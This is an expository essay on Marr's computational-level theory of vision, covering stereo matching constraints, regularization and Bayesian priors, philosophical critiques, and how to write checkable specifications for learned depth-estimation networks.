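# Computational-level specifications for learned perception models, and how their outputs are tested

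## Recovering a scene from images, and what a specification of that task says

A perception system infers facts about its surroundings from sensor readings. In vision, the readings are images, which are arrays of light intensities, and the facts are often geometric, such as how far away a surface is or what shape it has. Animals do this with eyes and brains, and cars, robots and phones now do part of it with neural networks trained on large collections of images.

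To judge whether such a network does its job properly, one needs a computational-level specification, which states what a perception system must compute from its input and what assumptions about the world make that the right thing to compute. The idea goes back to David Marr, a British neuroscientist who joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1973. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his posthumous book *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalled that in the 1960s almost no one realised machine vision was difficult, because people are so good at seeing.

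### One image, many scenes

In the simplest model of a camera, light from the scene passes through a small hole and lands on a flat image. Put the origin at the hole and let Z be the distance to a scene point, measured along the direction in which the camera faces. A point at (X, Y, Z) then appears at the image position

x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z,

where f is the focal length, the distance from the hole to the image, expressed in pixels. Now double X, Y and Z together. The values of x and y stay the same. Every point on the line that runs from the hole out through a given pixel lands on that pixel, so the image fixes the direction of a surface point and leaves its distance open.

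The same ambiguity applies to whole scenes. A doll's house half a metre from the camera and a real house twenty times its size at ten metres can produce the same picture. Shape is ambiguous as well as size, because the point behind each pixel could move along its own line of sight, independently of its neighbours, without changing the image, given suitably coloured surfaces. One image is therefore compatible with infinitely many scenes, most of them bizarre. Recovering the scene means reversing the ordinary calculation that takes a scene to an image. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, and here it has no unique solution.

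The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube. Marr said that the drawing's depth has collapsed and that human vision recovers the missing dimension in two ways, with perception flipping between them. Infinitely many wire figures would project to the same twelve lines. People see only two of them, both cubes, although nothing in the drawing distinguishes those two from the rest.

Extra images do not remove the problem by themselves. Marr (1976) pointed out in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* that, in general, one cannot infer anything about an object's shape from a set of views without some further assumption, because the object might have changed shape between views. His student Shimon Ullman assumed that the objects are rigid, and on that basis worked out how to recover shape from motion. Shading poses a similar difficulty, because the brightness of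 a point in an image depends jointly on the illumination, the surface's reflectance and geometry, and the viewpoint. In 1975 Berthold Horn, also at MIT, wrote down a differential equation that relates brightness to geometry, but one can solve it for the geometry only if one knows the other factors.

Any system that reports depth from an image therefore uses information that isn't in the image. This information may be a natural constraint, meaning a general regularity of the physical world that narrows the possible answers, such as the smoothness of most surfaces. It may also be a pattern that happened to hold in the system's training photographs.

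### Depth from two images

A vision system that recovers distance usually outputs a depth map, which gives the distance Z to the surface seen at each pixel. Distance is easy to calculate with two cameras if one knows which points in their images match.

Place a second camera to the right of the first, at a distance B, facing the same way. A scene point with sideways position X relative to the left camera has position X − B relative to the right one. It appears at fX/Z in the left image and at f(X − B)/Z in the right. Subtract the second from the first and X drops out:

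d = fB/Z, and so Z = fB/d.

The disparity d is the horizontal shift, in pixels, between the positions of one scene point in the left and right images. With a focal length of 700 pixels, cameras half a metre apart and a disparity of 35 pixels, the depth is 700 × 0.5 / 35 = 10 metres.

Because depth varies as one over disparity, an error of one pixel costs little nearby and a good deal far away. At 10 metres it shifts the answer by about 30 centimetres. A surface at 50 metres has a disparity of just 7 pixels, and a system that measures 6 instead will place it at 58 metres. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, derived the corresponding relation for a pair of eyes, with disparity as an angle, and likewise found that the proportional change in distance for a given change in disparity depends on how far away the surface is. (Readers who go back to him should know that he kept the word "depth" for distance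 as the viewer perceives it.)

All of this presupposes that the two image points show the same scene point. Finding such pairs is called stereo matching, and Marr considered it, rather than the trigonometry, the difficult part of the task. Even sharp features can be matched incorrectly. A round lamppost has a crisp outline in each eye's image, but the outline marks where the surface curves out of sight, which happens along a different line on the post for each eye. Matching the outlines therefore gives the wrong distance.

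Repeated features are a worse obstacle to matching the two images. If each image contains four identical dots, there are sixteen possible pairings of a left dot with a right dot, and the images alone don't rule any out. Choosing among them requires facts about surfaces, chiefly that a surface point is in one place at a time and that matter forms mostly smooth objects.

### Marr's three levels

Marr wanted to describe vision in a way that kept facts of this sort separate from the details of brains and programs. He used the example of a supermarket cash register, which can be studied at three levels. The computational level covers what the register does, which is add, and why. The second level covers representation and algorithm, for instance Arabic numerals and adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The third covers the physical machinery, such as cogs or transistors. A child adding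 on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register with quite different hardware. Marr also mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that ran a standard algorithm for playing tic-tac-toe without losing.

The choice of three levels is not very important. Marr's 1976 working paper had four, with mechanisms and hardware counted separately, and *Representing Visual Information* (Marr, 1977) had two, the theory of the task and the algorithm. Every version includes the top level, which Marr considered the most important because the computations that underlie perception depend more on the problem being solved than on the hardware.

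The levels constrain each other only loosely. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio published one algorithm for stereo matching in 1976 and a different one in 1979. They concluded from experiments on human observers that the brain does not use the first, but Marr insisted that the computational theory was the same for both. Similarly, whether a neural network satisfies a computational-level specification is not determined by how closely its internal steps resemble an algorithm that a person would write.

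Marr complained that artificial intelligence researchers of his day had for too long treated a heuristic program for a task as if it were a theory of the task. One result was that people often had to run the program to find out whether it would handle a particular case. Much the same is true of a trained network today, with the added difficulty that no one wrote down its rules.

### What is computed, and why that

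The top level has two parts, a "what" and a "why", and the "why" is easy to overlook. For the cash register, the "what" is addition, and the "why" is an argument that addition, rather than multiplication or any other operation, is the right way to combine prices. Marr gave four rules that shoppers would accept: buying nothing costs nothing and adds nothing to the bill; the order of the goods doesn't change the total; splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't change the total; and returning an item for a refund cancels its cost. He said it is a theorem that these rules define addition.

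Strictly, Marr's four rules do not single out addition. A till that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root of the total obeys all four, yet it charges about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. Excluding it requires another rule, for example that n items at a penny each cost n pence. Together with the rule about piles, this forces ordinary addition on whole pennies. The slip does not undermine Marr's general idea, but it shows that a wrong function can satisfy every constraint in a sensible list that looks complete. A specification for vision runs the same risk, and its constraints are much less obvious.

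In vision, the "what" is a function from images to some property of the scene, and the "why" is a justification based on physical facts. Marr described isolating constraints "both powerful enough to allow a process to be defined and generally true" as a central theme of his inquiry. These two requirements conflict because a stronger assumption settles more cases but has more exceptions. The constraint is built into the design as an assumption that, as Marr put it, may or may not be internally verifiable, meaning that the system cannot always check it against the image.

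Oron Shagrir, in *Marr on computational-level theories* (2010), reads the "why" as a separate part of the theory that explains why the computed function is appropriate for the visual task. In Marr's theory of edge detection, for example, early vision smooths the image, takes a second derivative of its brightness and finds where the result crosses zero. That is the "what", and it is purely mathematical. As Shagrir and Bechtel point out in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Marr himself denied that the resulting marks can be called edges without a further argument. The argument is that, in our world, sharp changes in reflected light tend to occur along physical edges such as the boundaries of objects.

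The same two philosophers imagine a world of spiky surfaces, where stereo disparity jumps almost everywhere. A matching procedure that looks for smoothly varying disparity would be useless there. It might find no solution, and if it did find one, there would be no reason to think the matches were correct. The system itself could be the same in that world and ours. Whether the function is the right one depends on the surroundings, so inspecting the function alone cannot settle the question.

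Other philosophers read Marr differently. On what Shagrir and Bechtel call the standard interpretation, the computational level only identifies the task by its inputs and outputs, and the lower levels provide the explanation. Frances Egan takes the computational level to specify only a mathematical function. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat it as a sketch of a mechanism whose parts still need to be filled in. I think there is no serious doubt that the text supports including the "why", because the 1977 paper defines a computational theory by "what is being computed and why" and makes deriving the constraints a task for the theory of vision.

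Shagrir also makes a claim that has weaker support, that the "why" works by showing a similarity of structure between processes in the visual system and processes in the world. The best example comes from outside vision proper. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, describe a network in the brainstem that turns signals for eye velocity into signals for eye position. The network computes an integral, which is the right operation because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity. Bechtel and Shagrir concede, however, that Marr never discusses such similarities explicitly. Testing a learned model requires only the more modest claim that a specification includes the facts about the world that make the function appropriate. The function does not have to be optimal, since a rule of thumb can have a good "why" if it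 exploits a real relation between cue and outcome.

### Three kinds of learned model

Three families of neural network now recover depth and shape from images. A stereo network takes a left and a right image and outputs a disparity d for each pixel. Depth is then Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length and B is the distance between the cameras. A single-image depth network takes one photograph and outputs a depth map. One photograph doesn't determine the scene's overall scale, so many of these networks report only relative depth. A feed-forward 3D reconstruction model, such as DUSt3R, VGGT or Depth Anything 3, takes two or more images (some accept a single one) and outputs camera positions and scene geometry in one pass. Older reconstruction software matches points across the images, then solves for the camera parameters and the geometry step by step.

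Engineers train these networks in two main ways. The first is by example: the network receives images together with the correct depth or disparity, taken from a laser scanner, a computer-generated scene or an earlier reconstruction, and training adjusts its internal weights to shrink the error. The second is by image consistency, which needs no correct answers. For a stereo pair, the predicted disparity d(x) gives a recipe for rebuilding the left image L from the right image R, and training reduces the mismatch

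sum over pixels of |L(x) − R(x − d(x))|.

A single-image network can learn in this way too, if the second image is available during training and absent afterwards.

Engineers' choices supply some of the "why". Reducing the mismatch above makes sense only if a surface point looks alike from both cameras, which fails for mirrors. On a blank wall, many disparities rebuild the left image equally well, so engineers commonly add a smoothness assumption by penalizing abrupt changes in depth. Many stereo networks also compare the two images only along matching rows, following the epipolar constraint, the geometric rule that a point seen in one view must lie on a particular line in the other. But building an assumption into the training or the network does not guarantee that the finished network relies on it for its answers.

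Suppose a stereo rig with the focal length and spacing used earlier sits 1.5 metres above a flat road, facing straight ahead. A point on the road 10 metres away has a disparity of 35 pixels. It also appears 700 × 1.5 / 10 = 105 pixels below the horizon, so a network could get the right depth from the point's height in the image alone and ignore the second camera. The two methods agree exactly on flat road. But the underside of a trailer, half a metre above the road and 10 metres away, also has a disparity of 35 pixels and appears only 70 pixels below the horizon, so the method based on image height gives a depth of 15 metres.

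Height in the image is here a correlation in the training images that predicts the right answer but is not one of the specification's natural constraints. A decision rule built on such a correlation is called a shortcut. It succeeds on ordinary test data and fails when the correlation no longer holds. Whether using a shortcut matters while the outputs are still right is disputed. Input-output pairs from flat roads cannot show whether a network uses the shortcut or the specification's constraints. Training provides only such pairs, or images to reconcile, with no explanation of why the answers are correct. Other evidence is therefore needed to show that a trained network meets the specification.

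## Deriving the specification from assumptions about the world

Someone has to derive a specification before a network can be checked against it. For stereo matching, Marr and Poggio (1976) derived much of the specification in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity* by turning facts about surfaces into rules for pairing image points. Marr later argued that these rules are strong enough to single out the right pairs. That claim needs a separate argument, because a rule can hold for every correct answer and still allow many wrong ones.

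### From surfaces to matching rules

The theory rests on two physical facts: a surface point is in one place at a time, and matter forms mostly smooth objects. "Smooth" means that variations in the surface's depth are small compared with its distance from the viewer. For example, when the stereo rig described earlier views a wall from ten metres, a brick that sticks out by five millimetres changes the disparity by less than a fiftieth of a pixel.

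Neither fact is about images. They bear on images only if each item that the system matches marks a definite place on a surface, and the brightness of a single pixel often fails this condition. Marr and Poggio give the example of a goldfish in a bowl. Many points in the image receive light from the bowl and the fish together, so they have no single position in space. A sharp change in brightness is safer, since it usually comes from the fish alone, the bowl alone or a reflection. Marr and Poggio therefore proposed to match edges, line segments, blobs and the ends of lines, and they drew two rules from the physical facts:

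- Uniqueness: each item in each image receives at most one disparity.
- Continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere in the image. The "almost" is there because depth jumps at the boundaries of objects, which take up only a small fraction of the image's area.

Marr later added a compatibility rule, under which two items can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. In an image made of dots, black dots can match only black dots. The philosopher Morton, in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success* (1988), points out that this rule depends on a further assumption, that both eyes produce similar descriptions of the same feature, and does not follow from either physical fact.

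### The argument that the rules are enough

Marr's "fundamental assumption of stereopsis" is that a matching of sufficiently detailed images is physically correct if it obeys the rules.

1. Each matched item marks a definite place on a surface, and looks alike from both viewpoints.
2. A surface point has one position at a time, and surfaces are mostly smooth.
3. So the physically correct matching obeys compatibility, uniqueness and continuity.
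4. If the images contain enough detail, only one matching obeys all of them.
5. So a matching that obeys them is the physically correct one.

The reasoning is valid, because if the correct matching obeys the rules and only one matching does, that matching must be the correct one. Physics supports the first premise, that the correct matching obeys the rules. The second premise, that no other matching obeys them, is mathematical, and Marr agreed that a sceptic would be right to demand a separate demonstration of it. He wrote that isolating such an assumption and establishing that it is valid was exactly what he meant by the computational theory of a process.

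However, the mathematical claim is false if taken literally. Uniqueness allows each item at most one disparity, so a matching that pairs nothing satisfies the rules, and so does the correct matching with a few pairs deleted. The argument also needs a requirement to match as many items as possible. Marr's demonstration tacitly relies on this requirement, because it works by counting matches.

### Four dots in each image

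Suppose the left image contains four identical dots on one row, at 50, 60, 70 and 80 pixels, and the right image contains four at 10, 20, 30 and 40. With the same stereo rig, the 16 candidate pairs lie at seven different depths.

| Disparity (pixels) | Candidate pairs | Depth (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 3 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 4 | 8.75 |
| 50 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.8 |
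| 70 | 1 | 5.0 |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair all the dots one to one, all of which satisfy uniqueness. Continuity narrows the choice much further. The four disparities add up to the same total in every pairing, the sum of the left positions minus the sum of the right, which is 260 − 100 = 160. If all four are equal, each must be 40, so exactly one complete matching has constant disparity, and it pairs the dots in order from left to right. The other 23 put the dots at more than one depth. For example, swapping the partners of the two middle dots puts one of them at 11.7 metres and the other at 7.

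But a matching need not be complete. Shifting the pairing by one dot matches the left dots at 50, 60 and 70 with the right dots at 20, 30 and 40, and leaves one dot unmatched in each image. These three matches satisfy uniqueness and are perfectly smooth, because they all have a disparity of 30. The complete matching has four matches, but it is preferred over this one only if the specification favors matching more dots.

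The rival interpretation might also be correct. For example, the scene could be five evenly spaced dots on a wall 11.7 metres away, seen through an opening in a plain screen 8.75 metres away. The left edge of the opening hides the leftmost dot from the left camera, and the right edge hides the rightmost dot from the right camera. Each camera then sees four dots, in exactly the positions given above. No procedure that works from these dots alone can distinguish this scene from four dots on the screen.

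Adding more evenly spaced dots doesn't help. A row of a hundred gives a hundred matches at one disparity and ninety-nine at the next, which is why railings and wallpaper are difficult for stereo systems. People make a related mistake when two nails stand one directly behind the other, midway between the eyes. Each eye sees two nails, and observers tend to see them side by side at equal depth. This percept is wrong even though it satisfies uniqueness and continuity.

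### How much detail is enough

Irregular surface markings break the tie, as Marr demonstrates with a white surface covered at random with black dots. The resulting images resemble random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns in which only disparity indicates depth. Let ν be the density of dots, the probability that a given position holds one. At the correct disparity, every dot in one image matches its counterpart in the other, so matches occur with density ν. At a wrong disparity, whether one position holds a dot is independent of whether the other does, so both hold one with probability ν².

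A patch of A positions therefore yields about Aν matches at the right disparity and Aν² at a wrong one. With 400 positions and a density ν of 5 per cent, that is 20 against 1. With only 25 positions, it is 1.25 against 0.06, and the patch may well contain no dot at all. Very dense patterns give a smaller ratio of correct to accidental matches. At 50 per cent, 400 positions give 200 correct matches and 100 accidental ones. Marr asked for a density of at least about 2 per cent and for disparity to change slowly enough that each patch is large. Continuity thus excludes scattered solutions and also allows a system to pool evidence over an area.

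The demonstration covers a special surface, and Marr presented it as the gist of an argument, with some subtleties left out. Real textures fall between random paint and railings, so a usable specification has to state where an image contains enough detail for the argument to apply.

### Two ways to run the rules

Marr and Poggio turned the rules into a network with one cell for each candidate pair, at image position (x, y) and disparity d. A cell's state C is 1 if the network currently accepts the pair and 0 if it does not. At each step the new state is

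C′(x, y, d) = σ( sum of C over S − ε · sum of C over O + C₀(x, y, d) ).

Here S is a neighbourhood of cells at the same disparity, whose support expresses continuity. O is the set of cells that use the same left or right item, and their opposition expresses uniqueness. The number ε sets the strength of the opposition, C₀ is the cell's starting state, and σ gives 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

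With the four dots, all 16 cells start at 1, and each has six competitors. Let S cover the whole row, and set both ε and the threshold to 0.5. A pair with a disparity of 40 has three supporters and scores 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so it survives. A pair at 30 or 50 has two supporters, scores 0 and drops out. The remaining pairs score lower and drop out too. On the next step, the survivors have no competitors left and score 4. Each rejected pair has no supporters and two competitors, so it scores 0 and stays out. The network has settled on the complete matching. It would go through the same steps if the dots were really on the wall behind the opening.

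Marr and Poggio's network recovered a stepped surface in 14 iterations from random-dot stereograms with a density of 50 per cent and seven permitted disparities. It also worked at densities below 10 per cent, though more slowly, and it filled in areas that contained no dots. At 5 per cent, they let the threshold adjust to the average activity. They also tried a square in which the two patterns agreed at the border and became unrelated towards the centre. There the network's state never stabilised, which is reasonable where no correct match exists.

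In *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, Marr and Poggio (1979) remarked that no one had shown that any of the cooperative algorithms then proposed for human stereo, including their own, worked on natural images. Their second algorithm avoids most false matches instead of resolving them. The number of false matches grows as a system considers a wider range of disparities or measures the images more finely. So the algorithm first compares heavily blurred images, which contain few edges, over a wide range. It then uses the rough result to align the images and compares sharper versions over a narrow range.

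*Computational Experiments with a Feature Based Stereo Algorithm* (Grimson, 1984) explains that the second algorithm uses continuity in a different place. Grimson's program searches for each edge's match within a limited range of disparities. If a region's true disparity is within that range, nearly every edge has a candidate match, except those visible to only one eye. If the true disparity is outside the range, about 70 per cent of edges still have a candidate by chance. The program therefore rejects a region when too few of its edges have candidates. This check makes sense only because neighbouring edges usually belong to one smooth surface. The program matched aerial photographs and laboratory scenes as well as dot patterns, so the theory applies to more than sprayed paint, although success on a set of photographs is weaker support than a proof.

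### A second case: structure from motion

Ullman's work on motion follows the same plan, with rigidity as the constraint. In 1979 he proved that three distinct views of four points on a rigid object determine the points' three-dimensional arrangement, provided that the points do not all lie in one plane. The theorem assumes orthographic projection, in which all lines of sight are parallel, as they nearly are for a small object far away. It also assumes that one knows which point is which from view to view. The arrangement is still ambiguous up to a reflection that exchanges near and far, as in the reversal of the Necker cube.

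A rough count suggests why three views suffice. Measure everything relative to one of the four points. The first view gives the horizontal and vertical positions of the other three and leaves their three depths unknown. Each later view adds three unknown angles of rotation and six measured coordinates. With three views there are 9 unknowns and 12 measurements. (The count is no substitute for the proof. With two views it balances, six against six, yet a whole family of rigid shapes still fits.)

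Because of the surplus of measurements, four points that move independently will almost never fit any rigid arrangement, so one can usually tell from the images when the rigidity assumption is false. Ullman therefore stated the assumption as a conditional: if a moving set of points has a unique interpretation as a rigid body, interpret it as one. The stereo rules offer much less protection against false assumptions, as the dots behind the opening show.

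### Constraints as penalties and as priors

Stereo and motion each needed a custom-made argument. In 1985 Poggio, Vincent Torre and Christof Koch proposed a common form for such problems, borrowed from the mathematics of regularization. A problem is well posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Many problems of early vision fail this test. The remedy is to choose the z that minimises

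‖Az − y‖² + λ‖Pz‖².

The list z holds the unknown properties of the scene, such as the disparity at every pixel, and y holds the measurements. A is the operator that turns a scene into the measurements it would produce, so the first term is the misfit between the proposed scene and the data. P computes the quantities that should be small under the natural constraint, such as the differences between neighbouring disparities. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squares of a list's entries, and the positive number λ sets the weight of the constraint relative to the data.

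Take three neighbouring pixels with disparities z₁, z₂ and z₃. The system has measured 10 at the first and 14 at the third, and the middle pixel is blank. Without the second term any value of z₂ fits equally well. With it, the quantity to minimise is

(z₁ − 10)² + (z₃ − 14)² + λ[(z₂ − z₁)² + (z₃ − z₂)²].

For λ = 1 the solution is 11, 12, 13. For λ = 0.1 it is about 10.2, 12, 13.8, and as λ grows without limit all three values approach 12. The penalty supplies the missing value but also pulls the other two away from their measurements. P does not change when all three disparities shift by the same amount, so the two measurements are needed to make the solution unique.

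The same expression has a Bayesian reading. Bayes' rule makes the probability of a scene, given the images, proportional to the probability of the images given that scene, multiplied by the scene's prior probability, the probability it had before the images arrived. Suppose that the measurements contain independent Gaussian errors with variance σ² (here σ is a standard deviation and has nothing to do with the network's threshold), and that the entries of Pz follow a Gaussian distribution with variance τ² around zero. Then

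p(z | y) ∝ exp(−‖Az − y‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖Pz‖²/2τ²).

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ² gives, apart from a constant, the regularization formula with λ = σ²/τ². The solution is therefore the most probable scene, and λ is no longer arbitrary. It increases with measurement noise and decreases as the surfaces in the world get rougher.

On this reading, the natural constraint that surfaces are generally smooth becomes a statement about how often disparities differ by a given amount, which one could compare with laser scans of real places. Exceptions become improbable instead of impossible, and a constraint can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A prior in favour of small disparities would account for the error with the two nails. Hoffman and Singh (2012), in *Computational evolutionary perception*, describe Bayesian decision theory as the probabilistic framework that modern vision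 research uses. Orlandi, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, disputes that Bayesian accounts are good solutions to the inverse problem. One limitation is that the formula combines a prior with data but doesn't specify where the prior comes from or establish whether it is true.

### Where uniqueness and continuity fail

Suppose that the three pixels above straddle the edge of a box, with the wall at a disparity of 10 and the box at 14. The smooth solution puts the middle pixel at 12, where there is no surface. This happens because the Gaussian prior gives large jumps extremely low probability, although almost every photograph contains some. A common repair is to cap the penalty for each jump. If λ is 1 and the cap is 1, the smooth solution 11, 12, 13 has a total penalty of 4, while 10, 10, 14 and 10, 14, 14 each have a total of only 1. The capped penalty therefore preserves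 the jump, but the data do not show which side of the blank pixel it falls on.

Jumps in depth also cause trouble for uniqueness. Suppose a post 5 metres away, with a disparity of 70 pixels, stands in front of a wall 10 metres away, with a disparity of 35. To the left of the post, the left camera sees a strip of wall that the post hides from the right camera. If the post is wide enough, the strip is 70 − 35 = 35 pixels wide, the difference between the two disparities. Nothing in the strip has a true match. The rule of at most one disparity allows for this, but a system that tries to match everything will produce false matches there. The strip's width gives the size of the jump in disparity. The side of the post on which the strip appears is also predictable, since a region that only the left camera sees must lie behind something to its right.

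Transparency violates the rule more directly. Through a dirty window, one pixel can have two correct disparities, one for the dirt and one for the street. Månsson observes in *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* that the physical fact behind the rule still holds, since each speck of dirt and each paving stone has one position. The step from surface points to image items fails, because one image item can correspond to two surface points.

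His main example is Panum's limiting case, in which one eye sees a single vertical bar and the other eye sees two. Three kinds of scene could produce these images. The two bars may lie exactly in line for the first eye, or an unseen surface may hide one bar or the other from that eye. All three scenes have a jump in depth near the bar. Strict uniqueness allows the single bar only one match and so loses the jump. Human observers see two bars at different depths, which suggests that they match the single bar twice.

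Månsson therefore proposes a conditional rule: items are matched one to one where corresponding regions contain equal numbers of similar items, and an item may have more than one match where the numbers differ. He reports that a network built on this rule performs accurately on a wide range of inputs, including several transparent surfaces at once. The rule handles more cases but is less able to exclude false matches, so whether it is better depends on the scenes one expects.

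Other researchers have added constraints. The ordering constraint favours matches that keep the same left-to-right order in both images, which holds for most scenes but not for the two nails. Another proposal limits the disparity gradient to 1. This gradient is the difference between two matches' disparities divided by the distance between the matches. Månsson doubts that human vision always respects that limit. Each added constraint resolves the matches in more images but introduces new exceptions, so a specification has to list the exceptions along with the rules.

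### Objections to Marr's programme

James Gibson, an American psychologist, would have rejected this approach because he held that vision picks up information already present in the light that reaches an active observer. Warren (2012) says in *Does this computational theory solve the right problem* that Marr borrowed much of his computational level, including natural constraints, from Gibson. Warren's *Information Is Where You Find It* sets out Gibson's argument that the inverse problem is the wrong problem. On this view, the function of vision is to keep an animal in contact with the properties that matter to its behaviour, not to reconstruct a true description of the physical world. Gibson also thought the usual account was circular, since it explains knowledge of the world by assuming that the perceiver already has some. He supposed instead that some variable in the light, however complex,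 specifies each property an animal can perceive.

The charge of circularity is easier to answer, because smoothness is a general regularity and a system can rely on it without having learned in advance where any particular wall is. Gibson's account needs regularities too. Warren writes that the light specifies properties because of physical and ecological laws, and in a world with different laws the same light would specify something else. So part of the dispute is whether the assumption belongs in a description of the perceiver or only in one of the environment.

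Better data might reduce the ambiguity. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* (2022) puts Gibson's theory into mathematical form and concludes that, given the whole field of light available from different viewpoints, vision is "a fully constrained, well-posed problem". But two photographs are a very small sample of that field, so the four dots remain ambiguous.

*A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* defends Marr's view of the goal of vision on the grounds that animals evidently plan with internal representations, for instance when they retrieve an object that is out of view, although the form of these representations is still unclear. Engineers choose the goal of an artificial depth system, so Gibson's view of animals is not an argument against specifying that goal.

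Morton raises a subtler difficulty about what one may infer from success. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that Marr's theory makes visual states depend on the environment, so two physically identical perceivers living successfully in worlds with different regularities would represent different things. Patricia Kitcher similarly concluded that the theory cannot be limited to formal features of what is in the head. Morton agrees that natural constraints explain why the matching rules succeed, but denies that they explain how the system runs, because the rules operate the same way whether their results are true or false. He adds that a theory of perception must leave room for error, so a representation must be able to keep its content when its normal cause is absent.

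Burge could answer that error makes sense only against a background of success, and Morton allows that this may be so. Morton's distinction holds whichever of them is right about the content of visual states. The four-dot network gives the same disparity, 40, for dots on the screen and for dots on the wall behind it. It is right in the first case because the scene satisfies the constraint, but nothing inside the network registers the difference. A system's success therefore shows that its rules suit the scenes it has met, not that it represents the constraint or can detect when the constraint fails.

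The most recent objection concerns method. Pillow's *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024) and Máté Lengyel's *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* (2024) present the two sides of a live debate held in 2019. Pillow thinks that Marr unduly favoured the computational level, that the levels are hard to separate in brains and neural networks, and that the division into three is arbitrary. His historical argument is the most relevant to vision. He says that starting from theory has worked for easy problems, such as locating a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism for this in 1948, long before anyone had evidence for the circuit. For hard problems such as object recognition, Pillow argues, it is difficult even to state what the system should compute. Marr's own tools,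 such as zero-crossings, proved dead ends, and learning from large datasets overtook them.

Lengyel still finds the framework valuable, and Mueller and Palmer's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* describes his position as pluralistic and building on Marr's insight. Pillow does not claim that the levels are worthless. His evidence is good evidence about how to build a working vision system, but it does not affect the derivation of the matching rules, because zero-crossings are a way of finding items to match. Uniqueness and continuity can still be used to judge a system that learns to find its items.

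His point about hard problems is stronger, and depth estimation is partly a hard problem. For two images, geometry and a short list of facts about surfaces provide most of the specification. Depth in a single photograph can be inferred from many regularities, such as level ground and the usual sizes of doors and people, but nobody has derived from them a set of rules comparable to Marr and Poggio's.

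## Stating the specification so that a learned model can be checked

Marr and Poggio's rules concern pairs of image features, but a trained stereo network outputs a number for each pixel. To check the network, researchers have to restate the theory as conditions on those numbers and say where the conditions apply. Few people who study networks do this. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend Marr's levels to researchers studying the internal workings of networks, and observe that existing studies often do not engage closely with the computational level, including the constraints the environment imposes.

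### Four clauses

A checkable specification has four clauses:

- Domain: which scenes and cameras the specification covers.
- Relation: what the output should be, given the scene.
- Tolerance: how far the output may depart from that value.
- Fallback: what the system should do where the images and the natural constraints leave the answer open.

Let s be a scene together with the cameras that view it, and I(s) the resulting images. Let W(s) be the well-determined region, the part of the image where the input and the natural constraints together fix one answer. The network's output at pixel p is N(I(s), p), and the true value is D(s, p). For every s in the domain, the network must satisfy

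|N(I(s), p) − D(s, p)| ≤ τ(s, p) for every pixel p in W(s),

where τ is the tolerance, and must follow the fallback clause at all other pixels.

Training sets a different goal. Engineers choose the network's weights w to minimise an average over m examples,

(1/m) · sum of ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w).

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct output, ℓ the loss, which measures the error on one example, and R a penalty on complicated weights. This formula fixes none of the four clauses outside the sample. A list of images doesn't determine which other images the specification covers. Labels from flat roads fit two different relations, as in the trailer example. The loss ranks small errors above large ones but sets no threshold for an acceptable error, and slight improvements on a hundred images can offset a gross error on one. The formula doesn't set the fallback either. A laser scanner can measure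 a blank wall, so training rewards the network for guessing the wall's depth. Where the scanner gets no reading, the loss usually omits the pixel, so the network's output there doesn't affect the loss.

Engineers usually fill the gap by assuming that a deployed model will receive images from the same distribution as its training images. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat this assumption as a specification and suggest writing it as a probabilistic program that generates inputs. Such a program would be a domain clause, but guarantees based on it usually concern average performance, so a network could misjudge every trailer and still do well if trailers are rare.

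### The clauses for stereo

Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, list conditions under which two images are enough to determine the distance to a scene point without learning. The surface must be Lambertian, meaning that it looks equally bright from every direction. It must also be locally smooth, seen under constant illumination, visible in both images and distinctively textured. The cameras' relative position must be known, and the images must be aligned so that matching points lie on the same row.

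Each condition rules out one kind of failure. For example, a highlight on a glossy car door falls on a different part of the door for each camera, so matching the two highlights gives the wrong distance. If the light changes between the two exposures, the same paint can have different brightness in the two images.

For stereo, the texture condition should be that no other position on the same row, within the permitted range of disparities, looks like a match. Wong and colleagues call a region distinctive if some measure of its appearance has an isolated peak there, but this is not enough for stereo. Each of the four dots from the earlier example stands out from its plain background in this way, yet it has four candidate partners in the other image. A long horizontal edge also fails the condition because it looks the same at every position along the row, even though it differs from what is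 above and below it.

With that amendment, the clauses can be written as follows:

- Domain: aligned image pairs from cameras with known focal length f and separation B, showing mostly smooth surfaces within a stated range of distances.
- Relation: at each pixel of the left image, the output is d = fB/Z, where Z is the distance, along the direction in which the cameras face, to the first surface on that pixel's line of sight.
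- Tolerance: the largest disparity error that the intended use can bear at that distance.
- Fallback: where any of the five conditions fails, the output is a marker meaning "undetermined", or a range of disparities that contains the true one.

The relation clause specifies which surface to measure and in which direction, both of which a dataset can leave vague. "First surface" means that the correct depth for a dirty window is the distance to the dirt, not to the street behind it. Wong and colleagues define depth as the distance from the camera's optical centre, which exceeds Z away from the middle of the image. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 350 pixels to the side is √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12 times as far from the optical centre as its Z. A network trained on one definition and tested on the other would seem to be wrong by about a tenth there, however accurate it was under the definition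 it was trained on.

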